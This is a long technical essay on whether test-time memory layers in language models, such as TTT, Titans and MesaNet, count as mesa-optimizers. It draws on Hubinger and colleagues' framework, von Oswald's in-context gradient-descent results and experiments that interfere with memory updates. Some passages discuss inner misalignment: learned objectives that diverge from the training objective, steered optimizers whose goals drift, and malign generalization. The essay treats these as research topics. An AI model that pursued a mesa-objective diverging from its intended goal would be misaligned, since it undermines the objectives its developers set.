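### Nearly everything minimizes something

If fitting values by least squares were enough to make something an optimizer, a spreadsheet cell that displays the average of a column would be an optimizer. The average minimizes the sum of squared differences from the numbers in the column, so for 4 and 10 the least-squares answer is 7. When the nth number arrives, the new average is the old average plus 1/n times the new number minus the old average. This update is the delta rule with a key fixed at 1 and a step size of 1/n.

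*Nested Learning* applies this view to all of deep learning. Behrouz, Razaviyayn and colleagues describe a model and its training process as a set of memories, each of which fits its own data under its own objective, and order these memories by how often they change. They define a memory very broadly, as anything that maps a set of keys to a set of values, which may be tokens, gradients or other quantities. Under this definition, backpropagation (the method that computes gradients in ordinary training) makes each layer a memory that links its inputs to the errors they led to. Adam, a widely used training algorithm, is the best possible memory for a certain squared-error objective on the gradients. Linear attention and standard self-attention also count as memories.

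Momentum, as used in ordinary training, is a decaying sum of past gradients. Each update often multiplies this sum by 0.9 and adds the new gradient, so the latest 43 gradients carry about 99% of the total weight. Behrouz and colleagues derive the sum as gradient descent on a dot-product objective with a penalty on size. The derivation is correct, but it gives no reason to think that updating the sum involves a search.

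Describing an update as a step on an objective is useful to designers because it suggests variants. Replacing the dot product in momentum's objective with squared error gives a version whose decay depends on the current gradient. On a test function of two variables with rapidly changing curvature, this version found the optimum sooner than standard momentum. One artificial function is weak evidence for a better training method, but the example shows why researchers like to write an update as an objective even when nobody thinks the component has goals.

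Such a wide use of "optimizer" would be a serious problem for the 2019 vocabulary. Hubinger and colleagues use image classifiers as an example of systems that are produced by optimization but generally don't optimize anything themselves. Many image classifiers now contain self-attention, which minimizes a weighted squared error. If that made them optimizers, they would no longer be an example of such systems.

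Measuring the amount of optimization can't by itself distinguish a search from an update to a data structure. Hubinger and colleagues measure optimization power in bits, counting the number of times an optimizer can halve the space of possibilities. If a memory stores one number with 256 possible settings, a write that leaves only one of them halves the space eight times, so it supplies 8 bits. An assignment statement also supplies 8 bits. In both cases the information arrived with the value, and the write only copied it. Hubinger and colleagues intended the measure for a different purpose, to argue that good performance requires a minimum amount of selection, either in training or in the trained model.

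Definitions based on effects count too many things as optimizers. Daniel Filan, who made the bottle cap a standard example, examined the idea that a system optimizes for a goal if the goal is better achieved than it would be with the system absent or scrambled. A bottle cap meets this condition, and so does a person's liver with respect to their bank balance, since people need a working liver to earn much money. A test-time memory could meet it too. If scrambling its weights halfway through the sentence about Nora's bicycle made the next-token prediction worse, the memory would count as optimizing for next-token prediction, even though the basic memory loss doesn't measure that.

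In *Frankfurt-style counterexamples for definitions of optimization*, Filan argues that real optimizers can fail the condition too. A memory would fail it if an attention layer would supply "bicycle" whenever the memory failed to. Removing the memory would then change nothing, whatever procedure it had been running. To tell whether a memory is optimizing, one therefore has to examine its mechanism as well as its effects.

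No agreed definition settles such cases. Hubinger and colleagues concede that "optimizer" has no general and precise definition, and *Defining optimization* describes finding one as a core research problem and lists "trivial optimization" among the difficult cases.

### Overwriting the memory in the middle of a text

Flint proposes a test that one can apply to a running system. He defines an optimizing system as one that moves toward a small set of target states from a wide range of starting states, and keeps doing so when something disturbs it. The square-root program passes because, if someone overwrites its current estimate while it is running, the next steps move the estimate back toward the square root of two. A satellite fails because it stays in its new orbit after a push. The bottle cap also fails, because a water molecule placed outside the bottle has no tendency to return.

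We can try this on a one-number memory by adding 3 to the stored number halfway through a text and checking whether later updates remove it. A purely additive memory keeps the extra 3 for the rest of the text, like the satellite. A delta-rule memory with a step size of ½ halves the error each time the same key arrives with its usual value, so 0.375 is left after three arrivals. A step size of 1 removes the error at the first arrival.

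With longer keys, the correction reaches only the parts of the memory that later keys overlap. If someone damaged the entry for Nora's bicycle and no similar key arrived before the final "her", the damage would still be there when the model read the entry. The memory recovers by fitting new pairs, so it can restore lost information only if the text repeats it.

Flint's definition also requires the target to stay the same, whereas the memory's target changes with every new key and value. He calls a system retargetable if a very small change can redirect it to another target, as when changing a few of a robot's memory registers makes it put a vase somewhere else. By this standard a test-time memory is extremely retargetable, since the outer network gives it a new target at every token. But the delta rule takes only one step toward each target, so there is little convergence for a perturbation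 to disturb unless the same key-value pairs recur.

Decay complicates the results because it can make a memory recover from a disturbance without any error correction. For example, suppose an additive memory halves its content before each write. If the value 4 keeps arriving with the same key, the memory goes from 0 to 4, 6, 7 and 7.5, and approaches 8 from any starting point. If a disturbance adds 3, half of that is gone by the next token. Von Oswald and colleagues derive the decay from a penalty on large weights, and the dot-product loss with that penalty is an objective whose minimum in this example is exactly 8. Still, a leaking bucket under a running tap settles at a fixed level in much the same way. Flint's test is meant to admit such cases. Under that test, a ball rolling to the bottom of a valley qualifies as a weak optimizing system, although nothing in the ball searches or represents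 an objective.

The most surprising result is that MesaNet, the design with the clearest search, doesn't recover when its estimate is disturbed partway through solving, although a few lines of ordinary gradient descent do. MesaNet's solver can start from any initial guess, but it computes the remaining error from the estimate only once, at the start, and then updates that error separately. If someone adds 3 to one entry of the estimate after the fourth round, the later rounds proceed exactly as they would have anyway, the stopping check succeeds, and the final estimate is 3 too high in that entry.

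This weakness matters when conjugate gradient runs on very large computers, where hardware faults can change a number during a calculation. *TwinCG* (2016) calls the method very unstable in general when such faults occur. *Resiliency in Numerical Algorithm Design for Extreme Scale Simulations* (2020) describes a self-stabilizing version that recomputes the remaining error at regular intervals, typically no more often than every ten rounds. MesaNet's solver averages about nine rounds with the stopping rule, so at that interval it would often finish before the first correction. The damage would be brief, though, because the solver starts afresh for every query.

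Searching and recovering from disturbances are therefore separate properties. A program that finds the best answer by solving an equation in one go has no intermediate estimate to overwrite, so we can learn little about it from Flint's test.

### Ranking the designs

The most promising reply to the triviality problem is that optimization comes in degrees. Flint compares a ball that rolls to the bottom of a valley with a robot that carries the ball there. A capable robot can lift the ball over a barrier that would stop it from rolling, and many systems lie between these two. Even if a running average optimizes a little, we can still ask how much more a given layer optimizes.

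The table applies this to the memories, with two features of their mechanism and the result of overwriting a stored number.

| Design | Does the stored update depend on the current error? | How often does the layer work on a pair? | What happens to an error in the stored weights or totals? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear attention | No | Once | It stays, or fades with decay |
| DeltaNet | Yes | Once | It shrinks when overlapping keys arrive |
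| Titans | Yes | Once, though momentum prolongs the effect | It shrinks when overlapping keys arrive, and fades with decay |
| Atlas | Yes | At every update while the pair is in the window | Updates push back wherever it affects pairs in the window |
| MesaNet | No | At every read, as part of the stored totals | New pairs dilute it, and it fades with decay |

The best first distinction is whether a step depends on the current error. *Nested Learning* uses a similar distinction to explain why backpropagation is more than linear attention applied to gradients. In linear attention, the content to store is fixed before the layer reads the memory, while in backpropagation it is an error that the current weights help to produce. The delta rule has this kind of feedback too, so its step can fairly be called an error-correcting write, which does more than an addition but doesn't compare alternatives.

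Above that line, the order depends on whether one values search or recovery more. MesaNet ranks first for search because it is the only design in the table that works in rounds on one problem until a check succeeds. It does much worse at recovery. If someone adds 6 to the total G in the worked example without a regularizer, the output rises from 7 to 10, and ten further arrivals of the value 7 bring it down only to 7.5. After the same ten arrivals, a delta-rule memory with a step size of ½ that started off by 3 would be off by about 0.003. Atlas combines search and recovery better than either MesaNet or the delta-rule memory, because it keeps correcting its errors on a pair for as long as the pair stays in the window.

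Hubinger and colleagues are most concerned about optimizers whose objectives and procedures generalize to the real world. All these designs rank low on that scale, which is the one that matters for safety. Even MesaNet's solver only solves for a vector inside one layer, and none of the candidate vectors is a plan or an action.

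## Can an objective written by engineers be a mesa-objective?

MesaNet's solver is the clearest example of search among these designs, but engineers wrote it, as they wrote the gradient steps of TTT-Linear and Titans. Hubinger and colleagues reserve "mesa-optimizer" for an optimizer that training finds and whose objective programmers do not directly specify. A test-time memory plainly fails the first condition. Whether it also fails the second depends on how much of the objective engineers specify when they choose a squared error.

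### Optimizers by design

Hubinger and colleagues distinguish mesa-optimization from meta-optimization, in which the task is to produce a good optimizer. A program that tunes the settings of gradient descent so that other networks train faster is a meta-optimizer. In mesa-optimization, the task can be anything, such as solving mazes or predicting text, and the model ends up optimizing because optimizing helps with the task. A tuned version of gradient descent is a learned optimizer of a sort, but they treat it as a separate subject.

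Test-time memory has features of both. Outer training tunes the memory's starting weights and step sizes, much as a meta-optimizer tunes gradient descent. In the basic design, though, outer training rewards only better next-token prediction, not a lower memory loss. It also can't remove gradient descent from the model. If the memory were useless for prediction, the step sizes might shrink toward zero, but the update rule would still be in the code.

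In 2019, the closest thing to a mesa-optimizer that Hubinger and colleagues could cite was a pair of recurrent networks from 2016. Researchers had trained them by reinforcement learning on many tasks, and the networks could then handle new tasks without retraining. The researchers concluded that each network must be running its own learning procedure, which nobody had written.

Two other examples in the 2019 paper look more like test-time memories. The agent TreeQN estimates the value of each action by searching a tree of possible futures in a learned internal representation. Universal Planning Networks plan by taking gradient steps. Hubinger and colleagues call TreeQN an optimizer "by design" and describe the planning networks' gradient steps as built in. They use both to show what an optimizer inside a network might look like, and add that a flexible enough network could perhaps learn the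 whole procedure. Like a planning network, a TTT layer takes gradient steps that engineers designed and gets most of its other weights from training, but its steps improve a store of associations rather than a plan.

However, the paper's wording isn't consistent. Its glossary defines a mesa-optimizer as a learned algorithm that is itself an optimizer, and a learned algorithm as whatever the base optimizer searches through. Training searches through the possible weights of a TreeQN agent, so under the glossary alone TreeQN might qualify. The conclusion also mentions that people might develop mesa-optimizers on purpose, which would make little sense if a deliberately designed system couldn't be a mesa-optimizer.

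### Hard-coding as a safety measure

Hubinger and colleagues discuss hard-coded optimization twice, both times as a possible remedy. In their discussion of what makes mesa-optimizers likely, they suggest that engineers could build in the optimization procedure and have the model supply only the objective. The more optimization the built-in procedure does, the less a model gains by developing its own. For example, learning tree search improves a game-playing program less if the program already has tree search built in.

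"Risks from Learned Optimization" suggests that hard-coding an optimizer might let programmers specify or train the mesa-objective directly, which could help with misaligned objectives. Ordinary training selects a model by its outputs, so a wrong objective can survive if it happens to produce good behavior. If engineers instead trained one part of a system to predict the reward and passed its predictions to a strong hard-coded optimizer, training would correct wrong predictions even when they would have led to good actions. This is only a partial remedy, because the predictor may still be wrong in situations unlike those in training.

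This second passage uses "mesa-objective" for something that programmers specify, which the paper's own definition excludes. Rohin Shah, another safety researcher, asked in a forum discussion whether the optimization algorithm has to be learned, since he would have expected the requirement to cover only the objective. Vladimir Mikulik, who co-wrote the paper, replied with a practical advantage of hard-coding the optimizer but didn't settle the question (Mikulik, in *All of Vlad Mikulik's Comments + Replies*). If the pieces learn as intended, the programmer has more access to the learned objective and more control over it, whereas in a large recurrent network that has learned to optimize, nobody knows which weights represent the objective. For this reason he would group even a learned optimizer with the hard-coded ones if its designers keep track of what it optimizes. Someone replying under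 *Conditions for Mesa-Optimization*, by Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, took a stricter view, writing that systems with hard-coded optimization "aren't mesa-optimizers".

By Mikulik's standard of access, the memory loss is partly open to inspection. Anyone with the code can read the squared error and compute it at any token. But the value the memory has to match is a list of numbers, and knowing that the memory is closer to it doesn't tell a programmer what the model has stored.

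### Gradient descent that nobody wrote

Researchers have also looked for the emergent case, in which ordinary training produces the optimizer. They started from in-context learning, a model's ability to get better at a task from examples in its input while its weights stay fixed. *Transformers learn in-context by gradient descent* (2022) proposed that a transformer does this by running gradient descent on a loss it constructs from its input. Much of the early evidence came from transformers trained specifically to solve regression problems from examples, which forced them to learn in context. Von Oswald, Schlegel and colleagues (2023), in *Uncovering mesa-optimization algorithms in Transformers*, tested transformers trained only to predict the next item in a sequence.

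Suppose a sequence begins 1, 2, 4, and each number is m times the one before. A predictor can treat this as a regression problem with two examples, 1 → 2 and 2 → 4, and the loss

½(2 − m)² + ½(4 − 2m)²

At m = 0 the gradient is −10, so one step of size 0.2 gives m = 2 and the correct forecast, 8. In the main experiments, the items were vectors and the multiplier was a random matrix that preserves their length, with some noise added. Every sequence had a new matrix, so to succeed a transformer had to work out the rule from each sequence instead of memorizing one matrix.

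The researchers first showed mathematically that a single layer of linear attention can take this gradient step if its weights make the key an earlier item, the value the item that followed it, and the query the latest item. They then trained such a layer from data, with each token containing both the current and the previous item. Its error converged to that of one gradient step with the best step size, and its weights showed the predicted pattern. When the researchers also allowed for a learned starting matrix, the match was perfect.

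This is the strongest result in the study, because the weights themselves match the theory. Training did not have to produce gradient descent from scratch, though, because linear attention is equivalent to a gradient step from zero on some regression problem whatever its weights are. Engineers had already supplied that arithmetic. Training found the step size and the pairing of each item with its successor, which made the step improve prediction.

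Training determined more of the algorithm in deeper networks. In a model with six layers of linear attention, the researchers could replace the original 3,200 numbers per attention head with 16 and lose almost no performance, but the resulting formula was too complicated to interpret as an optimizer. They therefore used probes, which are linear decoders that estimate a chosen quantity from a network's activations. The probes recovered the next item more accurately from deeper layers and later in the sequence, as expected if each layer improved the estimate. They also recovered a version of the input corrected for the curvature of the loss, which the researchers' theoretical multi-layer optimizer would need.

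Standard transformers gave similar results. Each token contained only the current item, and the first layer learned to copy the previous item next to it. As sequences got longer, the error of a seven-layer transformer fell almost exactly as it did for seven steps of the theoretical optimizer. The researchers had tuned that optimizer to predict well, not to imitate the transformer. But a probe can detect a quantity that later layers don't use, and two different algorithms can have the same error curve. The evidence that deep transformers run this optimizer is good but indirect, and it comes from artificial sequences.

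In a follow-up test, von Oswald and colleagues gave the trained transformers ordinary regression problems, written as an input, its answer, the next input, its answer, and so on. The transformers improved with more examples, although nobody had trained them for this. But they kept pairing every item with its successor, so they also tried to predict each new input from the previous answer, which was unrelated to it. These false pairs worsened the results, and a specially trained separator between examples improved them considerably. This is a mild version of the red-door maze, because the ability to fit pairs carried over to the new sequences, but the objective "predict every item from the one before" was right on the training sequences and partly wrong on the new ones.

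Later theoretical work has narrowed the claim. In *On Mesa-Optimization in Autoregressively Trained Transformers*, Zheng, Huang and colleagues (2024) studied one layer of linear attention that learns to predict sequences generated with a fixed multiplier and no noise. They proved that training converges to one step of gradient descent if the first item of each sequence comes from a suitable distribution, such as one where its entries are drawn independently from the same normal distribution with mean zero. The proof assumes that the starting weights already have the right pattern, so it shows that training keeps and tunes this pattern, but not that training finds it from a random start. The paper's simulations from a standard random start did support the result.

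Even when training produces the gradient step, the step may not predict well. Zheng and colleagues proved that the learned optimizer recovers the true rule only under a stricter condition, which isn't met when the first item is drawn from a standard bell curve. The doubling example suggests this is because one fixed step size can't suit sequences of every magnitude. If the sequence begins 2, 4, 8, the gradient at m = 0 is −40, and the step size of 0.2 that worked before gives m = 8 and a forecast of 64, when the right answer is 16. Zheng and colleagues also proved that for first items outside the suitable distributions, the trained layer generally doesn't perform plain gradient descent on this regression problem. Whether ordinary training produces this optimizer therefore depends on the data as well as the architecture.

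### From a warning to a layer

If transformers spend several layers approximating least squares, one layer that solves the problem exactly should be able to replace them. Von Oswald and colleagues built such a layer and called it the mesa-layer. A network of one standard attention layer followed by one mesa-layer predicted better than every other model they tried, including transformers with seven attention layers, on all three families of sequences. They count this as further evidence for their theory. It also fits the expectation that built-in optimization reduces the need for learned optimization, since one engineered layer did work that training had otherwise spread over several. But regression was nearly the whole task here, so we can't conclude from this result whether a built-in regression solver would make a language model less likely to learn, say, a planner.

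The name "mesa-layer" is odd because the layer's optimizer is inherent in the model, as is the one in its descendant, MesaNet. In the same paper, the researchers explain that they use "mesa-optimizer" to stress that training produced the optimizer and that it was not inherent in the model.

One reader on LessWrong, a forum where safety researchers discuss such work, joked that Hubinger had described the mesa-optimizer as a cautionary tale, and that capabilities researchers (who work on making AI more powerful) were now announcing the Mesa Layer from his classic paper. Another thought it better to understand mesa-optimization and engineer it than to have it emerge mysteriously. A third doubted that these layers would give much control over what a whole network ends up optimizing for, but thought it useful to know that a transformer builds a small training set out of its input, because a safety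 technique that removes the influence of harmful training examples might miss the ones the model assembles for itself.

Hubinger and colleagues warned about optimizers that arise unintentionally and whose objectives nobody can read. A layer with a published solver and loss is closer to the hard-coded alternative they proposed.

### Who sets which part

Engineers write the form of the memory loss, but outer training sets the projections. The doubling sequence is the easiest example for seeing how much the form leaves undetermined. Suppose each token contains the current number and the previous one, and the memory fits its pairs exactly.

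If the projections make the previous number the key and the current number the value, the memory learns to double, and the query 4 returns 8. If they do the reverse, the memory learns to halve, and the same query returns 2. If they select the current number for both, the memory learns to copy its input and returns 4. The loss and update rule in the code are the same in all three cases, but the first memory predicts the next number, the second reconstructs the previous one and the third repeats the current one.

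The projections also affect how the loss weighs different errors. If outer training makes one entry of every value vector three times as large, the same proportional error in that entry adds nine times as much to the loss. Engineers decide that errors are squared, but outer training determines what the errors measure and which ones matter most.

The table compares three engineered designs with the emergent case, taking the single trained layer of linear attention as its simplest example.

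| Design | Update algorithm | Form of the loss | What counts as key and value | Step size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TTT-Linear | Engineers: gradient descent | Engineers: squared error | Outer training | Outer training, up to a limit that engineers set |
| Titans | Engineers: gradient descent with momentum and decay | Engineers: squared error | Outer training | Outer training, through a rule that reads each token |
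| MesaNet | Engineers: conjugate gradient | Engineers: squared error with discounting and a penalty | Outer training | The solver computes it; engineers decide when the solver stops |
| Emergent case | Outer training, within an attention layer from engineers | Nobody wrote it; researchers inferred a squared prediction error | Outer training | Outer training |

The column for keys and values is the same in every row. If the origin test concerns only what an objective is about, the engineered memories pass it together with the emergent case. If it also concerns the optimizer, as Hubinger and colleagues' main definition requires, they fail, and only the emergent case has a claim. Even that claim is weaker for one layer than for seven, because the attention layer already supplies most of the algorithm. (Systems that learn the update rule itself would move the engineered rows closer to the last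 one.)

Another difficulty with calling the memory loss a mesa-objective, whoever wrote it, is that a mesa-optimizer is usually expected to run once per input, with an objective that agrees with the base objective on the training data. A forum commenter raised this objection after another reader called an image classifier a mesa-optimizer. The classifier recognizes a handwritten digit by running ten optimizations, one for each digit, and choosing the digit that best explains the picture. Each optimization's objective measures how well a model of one digit accounts for the image. A language model with test-time memories fits the usual description even less well, because its many memories all update throughout the text and their losses, in the basic design, don't measure next-token prediction.

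### Other ways to draw the line

An inner alignment problem can arise even if training didn't find the inner algorithm. *Mesa-Optimizers vs "Steered Optimizers"* (Byrnes, 2020) describes a system whose inner part is a program written by engineers. This program learns, builds a model of the world, plans and acts, and nobody resets it. A second part monitors it and sends rewards or other signals to steer it toward the right goals. The engineers know the program but not what goals it has formed at a given time, because these depend on what it has learned. They also can't simply write the goal into the code, since a concept such as "paperclip" doesn't exist in the program until it has run for a while.

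Byrnes thinks that, roughly, older parts of the human brain send signals that give the neocortex new goals, such as eating a new food again because it tasted wonderful. The neocortex can also resist, as when someone refuses a drug for fear of becoming addicted. From the point of view of whoever designed the signals, this resistance is a failure of inner alignment, and it can occur even if nobody searched for the neocortex's learning algorithm.

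A test-time memory shares some of this structure. Engineers wrote its update rule, its contents become harder to read as the text goes on, and the outer network directs it with keys and values while it runs. But Byrnes reserves "optimizer" for algorithms that use foresight to choose among actions, and the memory has no actions to choose among. It also starts over with each text. Still, his argument shows that engineers can write an algorithm without knowing what goal the system pursues.

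In *Is the term mesa optimizer too narrow?*, Matthew Barnett objects to the 2019 definition on different grounds. He imagines an agent that has to open chests with keys and learns the rule "go to the nearest key". A simple network could follow this rule without any search, and it would keep collecting keys when it should be opening chests. The definition would exclude this agent and, in his view, most human behavior. He prefers the term "malign generalization", which describes a system behaving so badly outside training that a complete failure would have been better. This term applies regardless of who wrote the optimizer or whether there is one.

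Mikulik agreed that the term was too specific but wanted to keep talking about goals. He separated two claims that the 2019 paper had combined. He was happy to drop the first, that agents are well described as optimizers. The second, which he called "Mesa≠Base", is that a system's own goals generally differ from the criterion that selected it. Hubinger replied that he uses "mesa-optimizer" in the narrower sense of something that mechanically implements search.

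The results from the transformers that paired answers with unrelated inputs support Barnett and Mikulik on this point. Von Oswald and colleagues ran the same regression problems through a least-squares program they had written, which also predicted every item from the one before. Its error curve was similar to the transformers', including a brief early rise caused by the false pairs. Both optimizers made the same mistake because they were fitting the same pairs, even though training had produced only one of them. In a test-time memory, the learned projections produce the pairs to be fitted.

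## Do trained models depend on the memory loss going down?

Outer training determines which pairs a memory has to fit, so it could produce pairs where the closeness of the fit barely affects the model's predictions. The memory loss would then fail the dependence test for a mesa-objective. Researchers can check this by interfering with the memory's updates and measuring how much worse the model's predictions become.

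Their experiments are relevant to three separate claims. The first is that a model predicts worse when its memory isn't updated from its starting weights. The second is that the updates have to lower the memory loss instead of raising it. The third is that the model stores key-value pairs in the memory and retrieves them with queries. One of these claims could be true of a model without the others. For example, a model might depend heavily on a memory that changes with the text even if nothing in that memory resembled a stored pair.

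### Four results against memorization

In *Test-Time Training with KV Binding Is Secretly Linear Attention*, Liu, Elflein and colleagues (2026) argue that test-time memories do not memorize. If a memory stored key-value pairs for later retrieval, they reason, a closer fit should help the model or at least not harm it, and the queries should resemble the keys. They tested this mainly on LaCT, which updates its memory once per large chunk of tokens. LaCT's memory is a small network with a hidden layer, updated on the dot-product loss with momentum and Muon. They used two LaCT models, a language model with 760 million parameters and a model that renders a scene from new viewpoints. They also tested ViTTT, an image classifier whose memory has a dot-product loss too.

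Giving trained models extra gradient steps at each update, with all other weights unchanged, lowered the memory loss, as expected. But the predicted text and the rendered views both got steadily worse with more steps.

They also reversed the memory's updates, so that every step raised the memory loss. This time they retrained the models from scratch so the outer network could adapt. The language model reached a perplexity of 16.19, slightly better than the original's 16.43. The image classifier improved from 79.34% to 79.61%, and the rendering model got slightly worse, from 25.94 to 25.85 decibels on a standard measure of image quality.

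Next, they plotted the keys and queries of the rendering model. The two formed clearly separate groups across its layers, so a memory fitted on keys is applied to queries unlike anything it was fitted on. This is weaker evidence against retrieval than it seems, because retrieval depends on which key a query matches best and not on whether the groups overlap. Suppose every query equals the matching key plus one fixed vector at right angles to all the keys. The groups would never overlap, but a matrix memory that started at zero would return the same answers as if the queries were identical to the keys. LaCT's memory is not a single matrix, so the example shows only that separate groups are compatible with retrieval.

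Finally, they read the memory with the key in place of the query. The language model's perplexity was 16.18, a little better than the original's, which suggests they retrained this model too. The other two models' performance hardly changed. Liu and colleagues conclude that the query does not work as a query. However, the change only makes each token read from the address it writes to, so a token can still find what earlier tokens with similar keys stored.

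None of these measurements tests retrieval directly. Perplexity averages over all tokens, and many tokens in a book are predictable from the sentences just before them. LaCT language models also cover those sentences with ordinary attention over a window of recent text. *Universal Test-Time Training* (Cai, Hu and colleagues, 2026) measured both prediction and retrieval for LaCT and three related designs. At 760 million parameters, the four designs' average losses differed by at most 0.0047, about half a percent in perplexity, but two of them scored 27.9% and 25.8% on a retrieval test. A change to the memory can therefore affect recall while barely changing perplexity.

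### The memory as a sum over tokens

Liu and colleagues explain their results by rewriting the memory as linear attention. Sun and colleagues had proved this for a matrix memory that starts at zero and takes one step over the whole text. The new theorem also covers memories with hidden layers, as long as the final layer is a plain matrix with no bias (a constant added to the output). Such a memory has the form

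f(x) = W h(x)

where h(x) is the output of the hidden layers and W is the final matrix. A gradient step on the pair from token i adds the product gᵢ hᵢ(kᵢ)ᵀ to W. Here hᵢ stands for the hidden layers as they were when token i arrived, and gᵢ is the step size times the direction in which a change to the memory's answer would lower the loss fastest. After token t, the output for the query is

oₜ = (W₀ + Σᵢ gᵢ hᵢ(kᵢ)ᵀ) hₜ₊₁(qₜ)

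where the sum runs over all tokens so far and W₀ is the final matrix's starting value. Each token contributes its vector gᵢ, weighted by how well its transformed key matches the transformed query. This is how linear attention works, with gᵢ in the role of the value. Momentum only multiplies each gᵢ by a number that reflects how long the write continues to have an effect.

With a dot-product loss, gᵢ is the step size times the value, and with a squared-error loss, it is the step size times the prediction error. In the earlier example with the values 4 and 10, the terms are 4 and 10 for the dot-product loss and 4 and 6 for the squared-error loss. The formula fits both memories, but only the squared-error memory overwrites the old value. So we can't tell whether later terms correct earlier ones just from the fact that an output is a sum over tokens.

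The theorem is also compatible with the layer being a memory, because linear attention is itself a simple kind of lookup, which is exact when the keys are orthogonal. The theorem is stronger evidence against the idea that a better optimizer must produce a better memory, because it shows the optimizer's refinements as transformations of keys, values and queries, which outer training can already transform.

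Two features of LaCT complicate the formula. LaCT rescales its weights after every update, which Liu and colleagues acknowledge turns the plain sum into a nested calculation. It also applies Muon to the accumulated gradient as a whole, which generally gives a different result from processing each token separately and adding the results, as their formula does. The output is still linear in the final matrix, but that matrix is no longer a simple running total.

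On this account, extra steps harm a trained model because they produce an attention operation different from the one the outer network learned to use. Gradient ascent reverses the sign of every gᵢ, and outer training can make up for this elsewhere. Keys and queries don't need to be similar because they have different roles in the formula. Reading with the key works because the key passes through the hidden layers twice, before and after the update, so the two results can differ.

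The researchers removed the added components step by step, until only linear attention remained, to see how much they contribute. Each row of the table keeps the changes from the rows above, and a dash means the change did not apply to that model.

| Design | Text (perplexity, lower is better) | Rendering (decibels, higher is better) | Classification accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 16.43 | 25.94 | 79.34% |
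| Update only the final layer | 15.93 | 25.97 | 79.63% |
| No rescaling of weights | 16.31 | 25.93 | – |
| One matrix, no hidden layer | 16.23 | 25.71 | 79.39% |
| No token-specific step sizes | 16.12 | 25.70 | – |
| No momentum | 15.97 | – | – |
| Plain gradients (linear attention) | 16.80 | 25.73 | 79.54% |

The models did best on all three tasks when they updated only the final layer and kept the hidden layers fixed during the text. Linear attention had a perplexity 0.37 higher than the original and 0.87 higher than the best variant. Nearly all of the drop in performance came with the last change, which for the language model removed Muon's orthogonalization, a step that evens out the strength of the different directions in an update. The simpler versions are also much faster, partly because they can process many tokens in parallel.

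This is good evidence that much of the optimizer is unnecessary, but not that the updates are, because linear attention still writes every pair into the memory.

### What gradient ascent can hide

The gradient-ascent result, which looks like the most serious problem for the memorization view, has a simple explanation when the loss is a dot product. Suppose an additive memory receives 4 and then 10 with the same key. Descent stores 14, and ascent stores −14. The next layer can recover 14 by multiplying the memory's output by −1, and outer training can learn that factor like any other weight.

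*Error Correction in Trained TTT Layers* (Hu, 2026) proves that this also works for deeper memories, under the dot-product loss and with a final layer that has no bias. A model that uses ascent can be switched to descent without changing its outputs on any text, by reversing the signs of the final layer's starting weights and of the weights that read the memory's output. The final layer remains the negative of the original's because its gradient doesn't depend on its own weights. The hidden layers update as before because their gradient changes sign with the final layer, which cancels the switch from ascent to descent.

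Hu confirmed the construction numerically over 11 steps and found no difference between the outputs. Momentum that starts at zero preserves the symmetry, as does normalizing the gradient, but a fixed bias could break it. In ViTTT, the code for ascent reverses only one of the memory's two branches, so only that branch needs the change of sign.

An ascent model that matches a descent model may therefore be doing the same calculation, storing −v where the other stores v. The loss in the code goes up, but if we count −v as the value, the same steps are ordinary descent. Liu and colleagues also noticed that learned weights can absorb the sign, and took the model's success as further evidence against memorization. Hu's proof weakens that inference, because a model that stores and retrieves perfectly would pass the same test. The proof removes the reason to expect ascent to do worse, but it doesn't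 guarantee that two separately trained models will find matching solutions.

For the dot-product loss, it doesn't matter whether the code lowers or raises the loss if outer training can adapt to it. This extends what the doubling sequence showed about the projections. Outer training determines what counts as a value, including its sign, so you can't tell which way the memory is being pushed just by reading the loss in the code.

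Squared error has no such symmetry. With a step size of 1, ascent moves the memory's answer away from the value by the size of the current error. Starting from zero, the answer goes to −4 when the 4 arrives. The error on the 10 is then 14, so the answer moves to −18. Reversing the sign at the output gives 18, which is the new value plus twice the old one, whereas descent gives 10. Reversing the sign can't recover descent's answer because ascent amplifies old values that descent would erase.

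Hu measured how much this lowers accuracy in a small classification task. In each trial, the model was given 12 labeled examples from eight classes and had to classify a new one. The classes were new in every trial, so the model had to learn them from the examples. Hu trained the model from scratch three times with each sign. Descent reached 79.5% accuracy and ascent 70.4%, with a spread of about half a point between runs.

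Guessing would give 12.5%, so even the ascent models got a lot of information through the memory. If Hu drew the labels independently, about a fifth of the trials contained no example of the right class, and the descent models were close to the best score that stored examples allow. The direction of the loss clearly mattered in this task. But the experiment used the same settings for ascent and descent, and tuning them separately might change the gap. The setup was also very different from a language model.

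### Interfering with trained models

Hu tested what trained language models depend on by changing the updates in two released TTT-Linear models, with 760 million and 1.3 billion parameters, without retraining them. The models predicted 100,303 tokens of *War and Peace* in 49 separate windows, each starting with a fresh memory.

TTT-Linear's loss is less simple than its description as a squared error suggests, because the layer normalizes the memory's answer before comparing it with the target. Normalization gives every answer y the same length, at least at the start of outer training. The squared distance to a target u is

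‖y − u‖² = ‖y‖² − 2 y·u + ‖u‖²

and if the length of y is fixed, only the dot product in the middle depends on the memory. The loss therefore starts out as a dot-product loss on the normalized answer, and the part of the gradient that comes from the memory's own prediction almost cancels.

Engineers chose the squared error, but outer training determines the size of its prediction part. The normalization also multiplies each entry of the answer by a learned number, and the prediction part returns as these numbers become unequal during outer training. In the two TTT-Linear models and a TTT-MLP model, Hu found that the length of the prediction part averaged 25% to 32% of the length of the whole gradient. Because the parts of the gradient can cancel, these percentages aren't the share of the update that corrects errors.

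The table shows the perplexity after each change.

| Change to the updates | 760 million parameters | 1.3 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| None | 12.77 | 11.34 |
| Prediction part removed | 13.15 | 11.68 |
| Prediction part removed, size matched | 13.13 | 11.66 |
| No updates | 54.18 | 50.56 |
| Direction reversed | 2,595.69 | 1,530.27 |

Freezing the memory at its starting weights multiplied perplexity by 4.2 in the smaller model and 4.5 in the larger one. This is strong evidence that these models depend on the updates. The test doesn't measure how well a model trained with a frozen memory would do, because that model would have learned to rely on its other parts.

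Reversing the updates did far more damage, multiplying perplexity by 203 and 135. The outer network evidently uses what the memory returns, and it does much worse with wrong contents than with no new contents. This is consistent with the good results that Liu and colleagues got with ascent, because their outer networks could adapt during retraining, while the rest of the model in Hu's test had been trained with the original sign. Even a dot-product memory would fail Hu's test, since it would return −14 to a layer that had learned to use 14. The test therefore shows that the model depends on the update direction it was trained with, but not that descent is better than ascent.

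Removing the prediction part had a much smaller effect. Hu rescaled what remained so that each token's gradient kept its original size, and perplexity rose by 2.8% to 2.9%. The increase was generally larger later in each window, which is consistent with uncorrected errors building up but could have other explanations. Some error correction may also have survived, because the normalization still made the update depend on the memory's current output.

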